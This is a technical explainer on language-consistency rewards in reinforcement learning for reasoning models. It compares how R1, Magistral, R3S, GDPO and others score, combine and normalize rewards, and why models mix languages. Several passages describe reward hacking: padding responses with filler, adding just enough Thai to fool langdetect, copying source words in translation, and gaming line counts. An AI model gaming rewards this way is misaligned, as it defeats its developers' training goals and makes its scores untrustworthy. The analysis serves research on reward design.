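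This works reasonably well when the target language and English use different scripts, as in all five cases. It would fail completely on French, because an all-English response contains only Latin letters. Some languages with non-Latin scripts are also hard to tell apart this way, since Ukrainian and Russian share most of their alphabet and many Japanese words consist entirely of Chinese characters. Looking words up in a dictionary would help, but "angle", "distance", "solution" and "triangle" are both French and English words.

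Technical terms and names complicate the count even when the languages use different scripts. Some of the trained models kept mostly to the target language, yet often 15–20% of their words still counted as English. The researchers traced these words to labels such as "Step 1", technical terms, units and the names of algorithms. In one Korean solution, the model gave the steps English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue" but explained them in Korean. The count treats such headings as English, and does the same with the name Dijkstra in a solution that uses Dijkstra's algorithm, though a Korean reader might reasonably object to the headings and would probably not mind the name.

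Language-consistency rewards can also penalize useful quotations. If someone asks in English what a Chinese proverb means, a good chain of thought will probably quote it. A strict ban gives that response 0, while the proportion rule deducts a little. When every response to the problem needs the quotation, the deduction is roughly the same for all of them and mostly cancels out. The danger is greater when some responses avoid the foreign words by doing the task less carefully.

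For a language without spaces, the result depends on how the program splits the text. The Chinese sentence "A 到 B 的距离是 3" means "the distance from A to B is 3". With the number left out and the letters A and B counted as English, the proportion of Chinese is:

| Way of splitting | Chinese units | English units | Proportion of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| At spaces | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Into words | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
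| Into characters | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |

The 0.95 score in the earlier example is uncertain for the same reason. If the program counts each Chinese character as a word and the 10 Chinese words have two characters each, the score is 190 out of 210, or 0.90. If the program splits at spaces and the 10 words form one unbroken string, the score is 190 out of 191, or more than 0.99.

A model can also raise a proportion-based score without removing any foreign words. Adding 200 words of English filler to the 200-word response with 10 Chinese words raises its score from 0.95 to 0.975. Adding 800 instead raises it to 0.99, but makes the response five times as long and no easier to read. Very short responses can also score well, since a single word in the right language scores 1.

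*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tests a simple alternative to the proportion reward. A response earned a fixed bonus if at least half of its words were in the target language and it had more than 10 words outside LaTeX, a minimum meant to exclude very short responses. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian problems with each reward. With no language reward, only 0.3% of its words on the test problems were Ukrainian. The proportion reward raised this to 81.6%, and the threshold reward to 85.0%. The model trained with the threshold reward went beyond half even though this did not increase the bonus, perhaps because a model that has started in one language tends to continue in it. The small difference between the two rewards means little because the test covered only one model and one language.

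### Problems with classifiers

A classifier doesn't have to assign each word to a language, but it needs enough text to identify the language. If an answer consists of a formula or a program, removing LaTeX and code can leave almost no text. Mistral's prompt asked for a self-contained summary, so a few sentences should usually remain. Short texts are even harder to classify when the languages are closely related. Mistral's training languages include both Spanish and Italian, and a correct response would lose its bonus if the classifier mislabeled a short Spanish sentence.

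A classifier that gives one label to a whole response can also miss extensive mixing. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced M-Thinker, a method from *Think Natively* (2025). M-Thinker applies a penalty of −1 unless the language identifier langdetect finds exactly one language, the user's, in both the thoughts and the answer. Given a probability problem in Thai, the trained model answered in a mix of Thai, English and Chinese, often within one line, but langdetect labelled the response as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

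That number measures how much better Thai fits the text than any other single language, not how much of the text is Thai. Thai letters are strong evidence for Thai, and the response contained many of them, partly because it began by copying the question. The final answer was correct, so the correctness reward did not penalize the response either.

Wang and colleagues attribute the jumble to another part of the reward. M-Thinker also rewards reasoning that a stronger model judges to be close to English reasoning on the same problem. The model could score well on this by using English and Chinese, then add just enough Thai to satisfy langdetect. A whole-response language reward was largely effective when they used it without the judge. A weak detector may therefore be good enough if no other part of the reward favours foreign words.

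*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same combination in machine translation. One of its rewards measured how well the words of a translation corresponded to those of the source text. Copying a source word gives a perfect correspondence, so this reward encouraged translations that mixed the two languages. GlotLID, which identifies over 1,600 languages, often failed to detect the mixing. Liu and colleagues added MaskLID, a tool that finds the mixed passages, and masked those passages before calculating the correspondence, so the copied words it found added nothing to the reward.

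Classifying smaller pieces of text is a more general remedy. Wang and colleagues removed the mathematics and ran langdetect on each line. They then divided the number of lines in the target language by the number of lines containing any natural language. For example, if the target is Thai, a response with 12 Thai lines, three English lines and five lines of only formulas scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. If formulas counted, a model could change its score by writing more or fewer of them. A response earned a language bonus if its score passed a threshold, which they raised from 10% to as much as 95% during training.

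The choice of threshold can change which method scores higher. At a threshold of 80%, 38.2% of the M-Thinker model's responses on a multilingual mathematics benchmark were both correct and consistent, compared with 37.9% for Wang and colleagues' own method. At 95%, the figures were 22.9% for M-Thinker and 34.3% for their method.

A model could also exploit line counting by putting all its English into one long line and writing many short lines in Thai. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that their model wrote somewhat longer lines. In French, the longest line of a response averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 for a model trained with a whole-response reward. But langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these longest lines to the target language, and a separate language model found mixing in no more than 1.6% of them. The second check is more convincing because the model had trained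 against langdetect and could have learned its weaknesses.

Even a line may be too large a unit if the language changes mid-sentence. To study reasoning in several languages, *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) ran fastText on overlapping windows of 100 characters and kept only labels with a confidence above 0.6. It recorded every language found in a step instead of choosing one. Smaller windows locate a code switch more precisely but give the classifier less text.

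### Checking only the arguments of a tool call

When a model calls an external program, the language of a single word can determine whether the call works. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, studied models that chose the right program but wrote its arguments (the values it needs) in the wrong language. For example, a user might order gluten-free bread in Spanish, and the model would send the order in English. The rest of the call consists of fixed names, so running a language classifier on the whole response would provide little information about this error.

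Their most detailed reward first checks the structure of the call. A response that selects the wrong program, for instance, receives −0.5 and no language score. If the structure is right, another language model gives each text argument 2.5 for an exact language match, 2.0 for the right language with a minor variation, and 1.0 for the wrong language. The reward is the average of these scores.

In one of their examples, two currency conversions have four text arguments between them. One response fills these with "euro", "dólares", "libras" and "dólares", and scores 1.375. The other writes "dollars" in both places where the first has "dólares", and scores 2.125. These totals imply that the target was English and that "euro", which is the same in both languages, earned full marks:

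$$\frac{2.5+1+1+1}{4}=1.375 \qquad \frac{2.5+2.5+1+2.5}{4}=2.125$$

A coarser version of the reward gave both responses 1.5.

Chauhan and colleagues also multiplied the reward by 1.5 or 3 for tokens inside argument values, so that training would concentrate on the words where the language could be wrong. Tripling the reward for these tokens raised the rate of language-consistent calls from 74.0% to 77.7% with GRPO, but lowered it from 71.1% to 50.8% with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. They attribute the drop to how their version of PPO normalizes advantages over a whole batch of different problems.

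The weighting emphasizes the argument tokens without distinguishing correct arguments from wrong ones. If the second currency response does better than its group, the extra weight reinforces the mistaken "libras" as strongly as the correct "dollars". Scoring each argument's tokens separately would avoid this, but training would then rely on the judge for every individual word.

Names remain a problem even for this narrow check. When a user asked in Spanish for a flight to París, the model trained with GRPO kept the Spanish spelling, which Chauhan and colleagues count as correct, while a fine-tuned model wrote "Paris", which they count as English. A real booking system might well work better with "Paris". Because the right language for a word can depend on the program that will read it, they used each program's specification to decide which values to translate when preparing their data. The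 reward was also not clearly better than training on worked examples. When they chose the best version of each model, fine-tuning alone reached 79.1% consistency, compared with 74.0% for GRPO without the extra weighting.

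## How the added rewards combine with correctness

GRPO needs a single number for each response, so a recipe with several rewards must combine them, and the rule it uses determines how training ranks imperfect responses. Three published recipes produce three different rankings of a correct answer reached in the wrong language and a wrong answer reached in the right one.

### Sums, gates and conditions

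DeepSeek added everything together. R1's reward was R1-Zero's sum of correctness and format, plus the proportion of words in the target language:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't state a weight for the language reward. If the correctness, format and language rewards each run from 0 to 1 and count equally, a perfect response earns 3. For general questions, whose answers no program can check, a reward model's score replaced the correctness reward. DeepSeek used reward-model scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final round, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

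Mistral made the format a gate, a rule that withholds reward unless a response meets a condition. Responses that pass the gate can then earn the other rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 0.1 + 0.9\,c + 0.1\,\ell - P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is 1 if the response passes the language check and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the length penalty of up to 0.1. The maximum reward is 1.1.

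*R3S* goes furthest, giving a response 0 unless it has the right format, stays in the target language and avoids repeating itself. A response that meets all three conditions earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. A response fails the repetition test if the same run of 20 tokens occurs twice, so a correct solution that quotes a long sentence of the problem twice could earn nothing.

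The table shows the reward each rule gives, excluding length and repetition. "Wrong language" means the whole chain of thought is in another language, and the last row applies only if DeepSeek's checker can still find the answer.

| Response | R1 | Magistral | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format, target language | 3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Correct, right format, wrong language | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right format, target language | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
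| Wrong, right format, wrong language | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct, wrong format, target language | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's rule gives a much higher reward to a correct answer in the wrong language than to a wrong answer in the right language. R1's sum rewards the two equally, and *R3S* rewards the wrong answer in the right language more. This is deliberate in *R3S*, which aims to teach a model to reason in languages such as Thai and Korean, and a correct answer reached in English doesn't serve that purpose.

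The reward for following the format can also depend on whether the answer is correct. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward for an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A correct answer earns 1, or 0.8 if the response breaks the format rules. A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the response follows all the rules, 0.1 if it only puts an answer inside the answer tags, and 0 otherwise. The penalty on correct answers is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the partial credit is meant to guide a model that is still learning the format.

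Apart from the partial credit, the formula is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format. Following the format rules raises the reward from 0.8 to 1 for a correct answer and from 0 to 0.2 for a wrong one. Because of the partial credit, a response that has its answer tags but breaks another format rule loses 0.2 if the answer is correct but only 0.1 if it is wrong.

### How much accuracy the language reward is worth

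If mixing languages helps a model find correct answers, the correctness and language rewards conflict. None of these papers calculates which should take priority, but their reward values imply an order.

Suppose that a model gets a problem right with probability $p$ when it keeps to one language and $q$ when it mixes. Under Mistral's rule, and ignoring length, its expected reward is $0.2 + 0.9p$ in one language and $0.1 + 0.9q$ with mixing. Mixing pays only if

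$$q - p > \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.11$$

So the model should keep to one language unless mixing raises its chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. This threshold applies only to mixing that the classifier detects. Foreign words it misses are not penalized, so even a tiny gain in accuracy would justify them.

For R1, suppose that a proportion $s$ of the words are foreign and that the language term has the same weight as correctness. If accuracy is $p$ in one language and $q$ with mixing, the expected rewards, leaving out format, are $p + 1$ and $q + 1 - s$. Mixing therefore increases the expected reward only if it improves accuracy by more than $s$. A model with 4% foreign words would earn a higher expected reward by removing them if they improve its accuracy by less than 4 points.

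R1's and Mistral's rewards therefore discourage different things. R1's falls slightly with every foreign word. A complete change of language can't increase the total reward, since $s$ would be 1 and accuracy would have to rise by 100 points to make up for it. Under Mistral's, accuracy would have to rise by the same 11 points whether the text is just mixed enough to be detected or written entirely in another language. Under the *R3S* reward, no gain in accuracy can make up for a detected violation, because any response in the wrong language earns 0.

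A developer could also give the language bonus only when the answer is correct. With a reward of 1 for correctness and a conditional bonus of 0.1, the expected reward is $1.1p$ for keeping to one language and $q$ for mixing, where $p$ and $q$ are the respective accuracies. Mixing therefore earns more if it raises accuracy by more than a tenth of $p$. That threshold is 3 percentage points when $p$ is 30% and 8 when $p$ is 80%, whereas an unconditional bonus of the same size has a threshold of 10 points at any accuracy. Making the bonus conditional thus reduces the pressure to keep to one language, especially on hard problems.

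Mistral published its weights, but R1's threshold of 4 points is based on an assumed language weight, because DeepSeek didn't state one. If the weight were 0.1, the threshold for 4% mixing would be only 0.4 points. The calculations also treat training as maximizing the average reward, which GRPO only approximates because it rescales rewards within each group.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

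This example uses R1's correctness and language rewards to score two groups of four responses. All of them follow the format, so the format reward is constant and cancels out. In the first group, all four answers are correct. Three of the chains of thought are entirely in the target language, and the fourth has 4% foreign words. In the second group, two answers are correct, one of them with 4% foreign words, and the two wrong answers don't mix languages.

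| Group | Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Three with no foreign words | 2.00 each | +0.58 each |
| All correct | One with 4% foreign words | 1.96 | −1.73 |
| Half correct | Correct, 4% foreign words | 1.96 | +0.96 |
| Half correct | Correct, no foreign words | 2.00 | +1.04 |
| Half correct | Two wrong, no foreign words | 1.00 each | −1.00 each |

The same 4% of foreign words lowers the advantage by 2.31 in the first group, about 28 times the 0.08 reduction in the second. Training discourages a correct answer in the first group more strongly than either wrong answer in the second.

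Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes this. In the second group, the rewards vary mainly because two answers are right and two are wrong, so the standard deviation is 0.49. In the first group, only the language score varies, so the standard deviation is 0.017, and dividing by such a small number turns a small difference into a large one.

For any group in which all the answers are right, or all wrong, the reward is a constant plus the language score $\ell_i$ multiplied by its weight $w$. The weight then cancels:

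$$A_i = \frac{w\,\ell_i - \operatorname{mean}(w\,\ell)}{\operatorname{std}(w\,\ell)} = \frac{\ell_i - \operatorname{mean}(\ell)}{\operatorname{std}(\ell)}$$

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for groups whose answers all agree. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but reducing the language weight from 1 to 0.1 would still have almost no effect on these groups. If all 16 responses in one of R1's groups were correct, and one had one foreign word in a thousand while the others had none, that response would have an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones.

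This problem hardly arises with a correctness reward alone. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend products and other items, compares rewards of 0 or 1 with fractional rewards. In a group of eight answers that includes both 0s and 1s, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it scales all such groups by similar amounts. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation has no such lower limit. The researchers tried a reward based on the proportion of people who had named an item, and found that one vote out of 40 could count for as much as a unanimous choice. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, in which they controlled the length of the recommendation lists, trained normally, so they regard the extreme magnification as a worst case.

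R1's language score is the fraction of words in the target language, so a name such as Dijkstra may lower it. This would hardly matter in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in a group where every answer is correct, it could determine which solution training discourages. Training would then make the correct mathematics in that solution less probable, along with the name.

The magnification can be useful, though, when a model solves a problem every time. Training on that problem can't improve accuracy any further, so it is a good opportunity to teach the model to keep to one language. The effect is harder to defend in groups where every answer is wrong, because an unconditional language reward raises the probability of the wrong solutions that mix languages least.

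Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much extra accuracy it takes to offset the language reward. Suppose GRPO used Mistral's rewards on groups of four, with two responses in one language and two that mix languages. If the model is right 30% of the time in one language, the earlier calculation puts the break-even accuracy for mixing at 41%. Averaging the advantages over all combinations of right and wrong answers raises it to about 50%, because the language bonus has its full effect whenever all four answers are right or all four are wrong. Larger groups are less often all right or all wrong, so the figure moves back towards 41%, though such groups remain common on very easy and very hard problems.

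*R3S* reports a larger loss of accuracy than the simple calculation would predict. One baseline added 0.1 to a correctness reward of 1 whenever the output was in the target language, so the switch in language should have lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness scored 40.6% on mathematics problems in Japanese but never gave a correct answer with its reasoning in Japanese. With the bonus, it reasoned in Japanese and scored 22.7%, a loss of almost 18 points. In Korean, the same bonus did not change the model's language. It scored 38.9%, and none of its correct answers came with Korean reasoning.

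The Japanese result doesn't prove that the standard deviation was responsible. At the start, the model had never solved a third of the English source problems used for training, and it had solved each of the others less than half the time. If the model can't solve a problem in any language, reasoning in Japanese can't lower its accuracy on that problem, so the model may have lost much less accuracy on the training problems than on the test. But such problems also produce many groups in which every answer is wrong, and the bonus has its full effect in those groups. The experiment tested a complete change of language, so it provides no direct evidence about language mixing.

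### What changes with Mistral's normalization and filter

Mistral doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. *Magistral* first subtracts the group's average reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

It then normalizes these values over a minibatch, the set of responses used for one update, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so every group in the minibatch has the same divisor. If the two example groups formed a whole minibatch, the divisor would be 0.35. The correct response with 4% foreign words in the all-correct group would have an advantage of −0.09 instead of −1.73, and the two wrong answers in the other group would have −1.41 each. Small differences in reward therefore remain small in the advantages, and the weights keep their intended meaning. The 11-point break-even also holds for the average advantage, as long as the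 divisor is roughly constant.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three algorithms use the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") only subtracts the average reward, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. The paper considers only rewards of 0 and 1, so a standard deviation of zero means that a group's answers are all right or all wrong.

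Adding a language reward makes Mistral's filter ambiguous, because rewards can then differ within a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Mistral removed groups with zero advantage, which *Magistral* equates with groups of only correct or only wrong answers. But if every response in a group is correct and only one misses the language bonus, the advantages are no longer zero. The formula in the paper keeps any group in which at least two rewards differ, so it would keep this one.

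If the filter uses only correctness, the language reward has no effect on problems that the model always or never solves. If it follows the formula, the model still learns from these problems to keep to one language, but weakly, because Mistral doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Mistral had also removed many such problems beforehand by sampling 16 solutions to each problem and discarding the problems that the model never solved or solved too easily. The ambiguity may therefore have affected only a small part of training.

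### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to GRPO's treatment of several rewards for a different reason. Suppose that a group has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one case the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. The better response meets one more goal than its rival in the first case and two more in the second, but GRPO gives it the same advantage in both. Their remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding them up:

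$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step normalizes the sums over the whole batch. In the example with two responses, the second case now has twice the advantage of the first.

The remedy can make matters worse when the language score barely varies. The next table shows the remedy applied to the two earlier groups, without the final step because it doesn't change the order of the responses.

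| Response | GRPO | Mistral's method | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, language weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct: no foreign words | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.58 | +0.06 |
| All correct: 4% foreign words | −1.73 | −0.09 | −1.73 | −0.17 |
| Half correct: correct, 4% foreign words | +0.96 | +1.36 | −0.73 | +0.83 |
| Half correct: correct, no foreign words | +1.04 | +1.47 | +1.58 | +1.06 |
| Half correct: wrong, no foreign words | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.42 | −0.94 |

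With equal weights, GDPO ranks a correct answer with 4% foreign words below both wrong answers in the half-correct group, because it scales up the small difference in language to count as much as the difference between right and wrong. The correct answer ranks above both wrong ones once the language weight is below about 0.87. Lowering the weight also reduces the language reward's effect in the all-correct group, which it can't do under GRPO. GDPO therefore gives developers more control over the strength of an added reward, as long as they don't leave the weights equal.

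Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming, with added rewards for format, length and bug-free code, but not for language. In the tool-calling task, the model earned up to 1 for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. GRPO without division by the standard deviation improved correctness as much as GDPO but never learned the format reliably. In mathematics, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

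The failure to learn the format suggests that removing the division by each group's standard deviation can make an added reward too weak. Mistral also left out this division, and its language bonus was a ninth of the correctness reward, but its model still followed the user's language closely. Mistral trained a much larger model and told it in the prompt which language to use, either of which could explain why a weak reward was enough.

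*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes the same separate normalization for models that identify objects in images. It argues that the format reward quickly approaches its maximum and then dominates the total, diluting the accuracy reward. But a format reward cancels out once every response in a group earns it, so the dilution can happen only while some responses still fail the format.

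### Putting correctness first

Liu and colleagues also found that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. The model tends to optimize for the easy reward even if its weight is small. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. For example, a response might earn its bonus for being short only if its answer is correct. Changes to the weights then had more predictable effects.

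Keeping to one language is probably easier than solving a competition problem, at least in a language that the model handles well, so the same advice could apply to a language reward. Giving the reward only to correct answers would stop training from rewarding wrong answers for their language. This condition would make no difference when every answer in a group is correct, because every response would then be eligible for the reward.

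Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, examine this gap. In their example, a group of eight responses is entirely correct, and one response has a slightly lower added reward than the rest. Under GDPO its advantage, before the final batch step, is −2.47, whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. In another group, four responses are correct with full added rewards and four are wrong with none. Each wrong answer there has an advantage of −1.87. A correct answer can thus lose more by a hundredth of a point in an added reward than a wrong answer loses by being wrong. (They use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which makes the numbers a little smaller than those from the formula that DeepSeek used.)

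Researchers measured the effect of added rewards by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Every task had a conditional reward for short responses, and writing also had a conditional reward from a reward model. Removing these added rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. By the end of training, 16% of the mathematics groups in each update contained only correct answers, so the added reward alone determined their advantages.

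One method adjusts the normalized scores of each added reward as little as possible while meeting two requirements. A response with a higher score on the main task must not receive a lower added score, and responses with a perfect score on the main task must all receive the same added score. In tests with three models, this method had a higher average score than GRPO, GDPO and five other methods, and did better than training without the added rewards.

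Leng and colleagues' method would be a poor choice for a language reward in mathematics, however. If correctness is either 0 or 1, the second requirement removes every difference in language reward among correct answers, and the condition has already set the language reward of wrong answers to 0. Training would then not favor one language over several, which protects accuracy completely but defeats the purpose of the reward. Leng and colleagues also describe a version that can keep some differences among perfect responses, but it needs partial scores on the main task, so it works the same way as the standard version when correctness is 0 or 1. For a developer who wants to control language, Mistral's normalization seems a better compromise because it keeps the preference for one language without magnifying it.

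### Published recipes

The following table gives the maximum size of each reward in several recipes from 2025 and 2026. "Required" marks a condition that a response must meet to earn any reward. The recipes are for mathematics or question answering, except the one in *Jais 3* (2026), which rewards an Arabic-centred model for following instructions.

| Recipe | Correctness | Format | Language | Other terms |
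|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (2025) | 1 | Same weight as correctness | None | None |
| R1 (2025) | 1 | Same weight as correctness | Proportion of words, weight not stated | Reward-model scores for general questions, weight not stated |
| *Magistral* (2025) | 0.9 | 0.1, required | 0.1 | Length penalty of up to 0.1 |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 0.9 | 0.1 | None | None |
| Tang and colleagues (2026) | 1 | 1 | None | None |
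| *R3S* (2026) | 1, or 0.1 if wrong | Required | Required | No repetition, required |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | 0.8 | 0.2, with partial credit | None | None |
| *Jais 3* (2026) | Proportion of instructions followed | Not stated | Penalty for letters in the wrong script | Penalties for repetition and for wrong length |

*Jais 3* penalizes Latin letters in Arabic answers and Arabic letters in English ones, and the penalty increases with their proportion. Code and other structured output are exempt because Latin letters are often unavoidable there. The penalty applies only to the text after the reasoning, so the model can mix languages freely in its chain of thought. R1's language reward is instead calculated only on the chain of thought.

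Tang and colleagues simply added the correctness and format rewards, but they changed how correctness was scored during training. For the easier problems, a program used fixed rules to compare each answer with the reference. When the problems became harder and their answers could take many forms, another language model judged whether each answer matched. This is a narrower task than judging quality, but a judge that sometimes accepts a wrong answer would still change the balance between correctness and format.

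The language weight for R1 is missing, so we can't calculate how much accuracy DeepSeek was prepared to trade for consistency. Weights of 0.1 and 1 would have very different effects in groups with both right and wrong answers, but almost the same effect in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. DeepSeek may no longer train this way. According to Liu and colleagues, its later model V3.2 dropped the division by the standard deviation, which makes the weight matter in every group.

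## Why reasoning models mix languages

The usual explanation for language mixing is that a model learns to mix languages during multilingual pretraining, and fine-tuning on single-language text then suppresses the mixing. On this account, a correctness reward later removes the pressure to keep to one language, and may even favour mixing. There is good evidence for the effect of pretraining. Controlled experiments also show that a correctness reward can change the language a model reasons in, but the best-known evidence about mixing itself is thin.

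### Mixed text in pretraining

DeepSeek attributed R1-Zero's language mixing to its base model, which was trained mostly on English and Chinese. Many documents combine the two languages, and a model could learn mixing from them. Learning each language from separate documents wouldn't necessarily teach it to combine them in one sentence.

In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found Chinese-English mixing in 0.4% of the documents in a large English collection of educational web pages and about 51% of those in a Chinese one. In the Chinese collection, about 3% of the mixed passages were whole English sentences and about a quarter of the passages were nonsense or detection errors. The rest were English words or names inside Chinese sentences, such as "Microsoft". A base model's training data therefore contains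 English words in Chinese text far more often than the reverse.

Mixing occurs in other language pairs too. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined a corpus of 240 billion tokens in which bilingual documents made up 2%. About 72% of the bilingual documents switched between languages, and many of those came from forums and shopping sites with reviews in several languages.

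Developers could filter out documents that mix languages, but this can make a model worse in the language it has seen less of. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small model on 100 times as much English as Chinese, then trained another after replacing the mixed documents with unmixed ones. The second model was much worse at predicting Chinese text, and its average accuracy on two Chinese benchmarks was 32.8%, compared with 37.9% for a control. The mixed documents seem to help a model apply what it learns in one language to another.

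### Mixing at each stage of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing through two families of models. They gave each model the 500 problems of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, once in English and once in Chinese. Their program removed the formulas and recorded a code switch wherever the text changed between Chinese characters and English words. It ignored single letters, function names such as "sin" and labels such as "ABC", because Chinese mathematical writing uses them too.

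The table gives their main results. The last column is for English problems, and the three before it are for Chinese problems.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses that mix | Switches per response | Tokens not in Chinese | Responses that mix, English problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0% |
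| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0% |
| R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0% |

In the Qwen family, the share of responses to Chinese problems that mixed languages fell from 14.8% to 8.8% after fine-tuning and human feedback, then rose to 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. On English problems, that model mixed languages in only 0.6% of responses, or three out of 500. Most of the mixing was therefore English appearing in Chinese reasoning, as in the pretraining text. English made up less than 5% of the tokens in the model's reasoning on the Chinese problems.

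Response length could have inflated the difference, since a longer response has more places where a switch can happen, but it can't account for most of it. Li and colleagues prompted the earlier models to reason at length, yet on the Chinese problems Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 672 tokens, compared with 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview. The instruct model switched about once every 2,000 tokens, while QwQ-32B-Preview switched about once every 217.

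Li and colleagues attribute the low rates of language mixing after fine-tuning to the examples, which are mostly in one language so that people can read them. Training from human feedback then rewards similar responses. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to match a target response but gives it no explicit signal against switching languages. Raising the probability of the right word indirectly lowers that of foreign words in the same context, but this effect may not carry over to the long, exploratory reasoning that comes later.

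The comparison doesn't prove that RLVR caused the rise. Li and colleagues call their claim preliminary because reasoning models usually also go through other training, including more fine-tuning. They also had no usable figure for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It mixed languages in 32.2% of its Chinese responses, but they disregarded this result because the model tended to ramble irrelevantly without stopping.

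Fine-tuning can also make a model mix languages more. DeepSeek distilled smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing models on reasoning samples from R1's training. Two of these mixed languages in 21.2% and 23.6% of their responses to Chinese problems, although they had no reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language chains of thought out of the samples. A filter for conspicuous mixing could easily miss occasional English terms, and the smaller models could have learned to mix languages from those.

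Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar effect of distillation using logic puzzles in six languages. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the resulting proportions:

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is the proportion of lines in language $\ell$. The entropy is zero if every line is in one language and rises as the proportions become more even. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it rose from 0.07 to 0.23 after distillation, and two Qwen models showed smaller increases. The increases came mainly on questions in languages other than English and Chinese. On Chinese questions, the entropy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model actually fell, from 0.26 to 0.09.

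However, entropy can overstate mixing here because Wang, Lange and colleagues appear to average the proportions over many responses before calculating it. A model that reasons entirely in Arabic half the time and entirely in English the other half would have high entropy without mixing languages in any one chain of thought.

### Why R1-Zero seemed to mix less than R1

The results for R1-Zero don't fit the usual explanation well. It is the only model in the table that had RLVR without fine-tuning first, and DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1 because R1-Zero mixed languages. Yet R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its responses to Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1.

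Li and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reduced language mixing in their experiments. During training, DeepSeek sampled tokens according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 1, so an improbable foreign word could sometimes appear. If a foreign word had a probability of one in 10,000 at each of 2,000 positions, random sampling would produce at least one foreign word in about 18% of responses, while greedy decoding would never produce any.

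Greedy decoding could explain why Li and colleagues saw less language mixing in R1-Zero than DeepSeek did. It doesn't by itself explain why R1 mixed languages more than R1-Zero, because they used greedy decoding for both models. R1's most probable next token must often have been in a different language.

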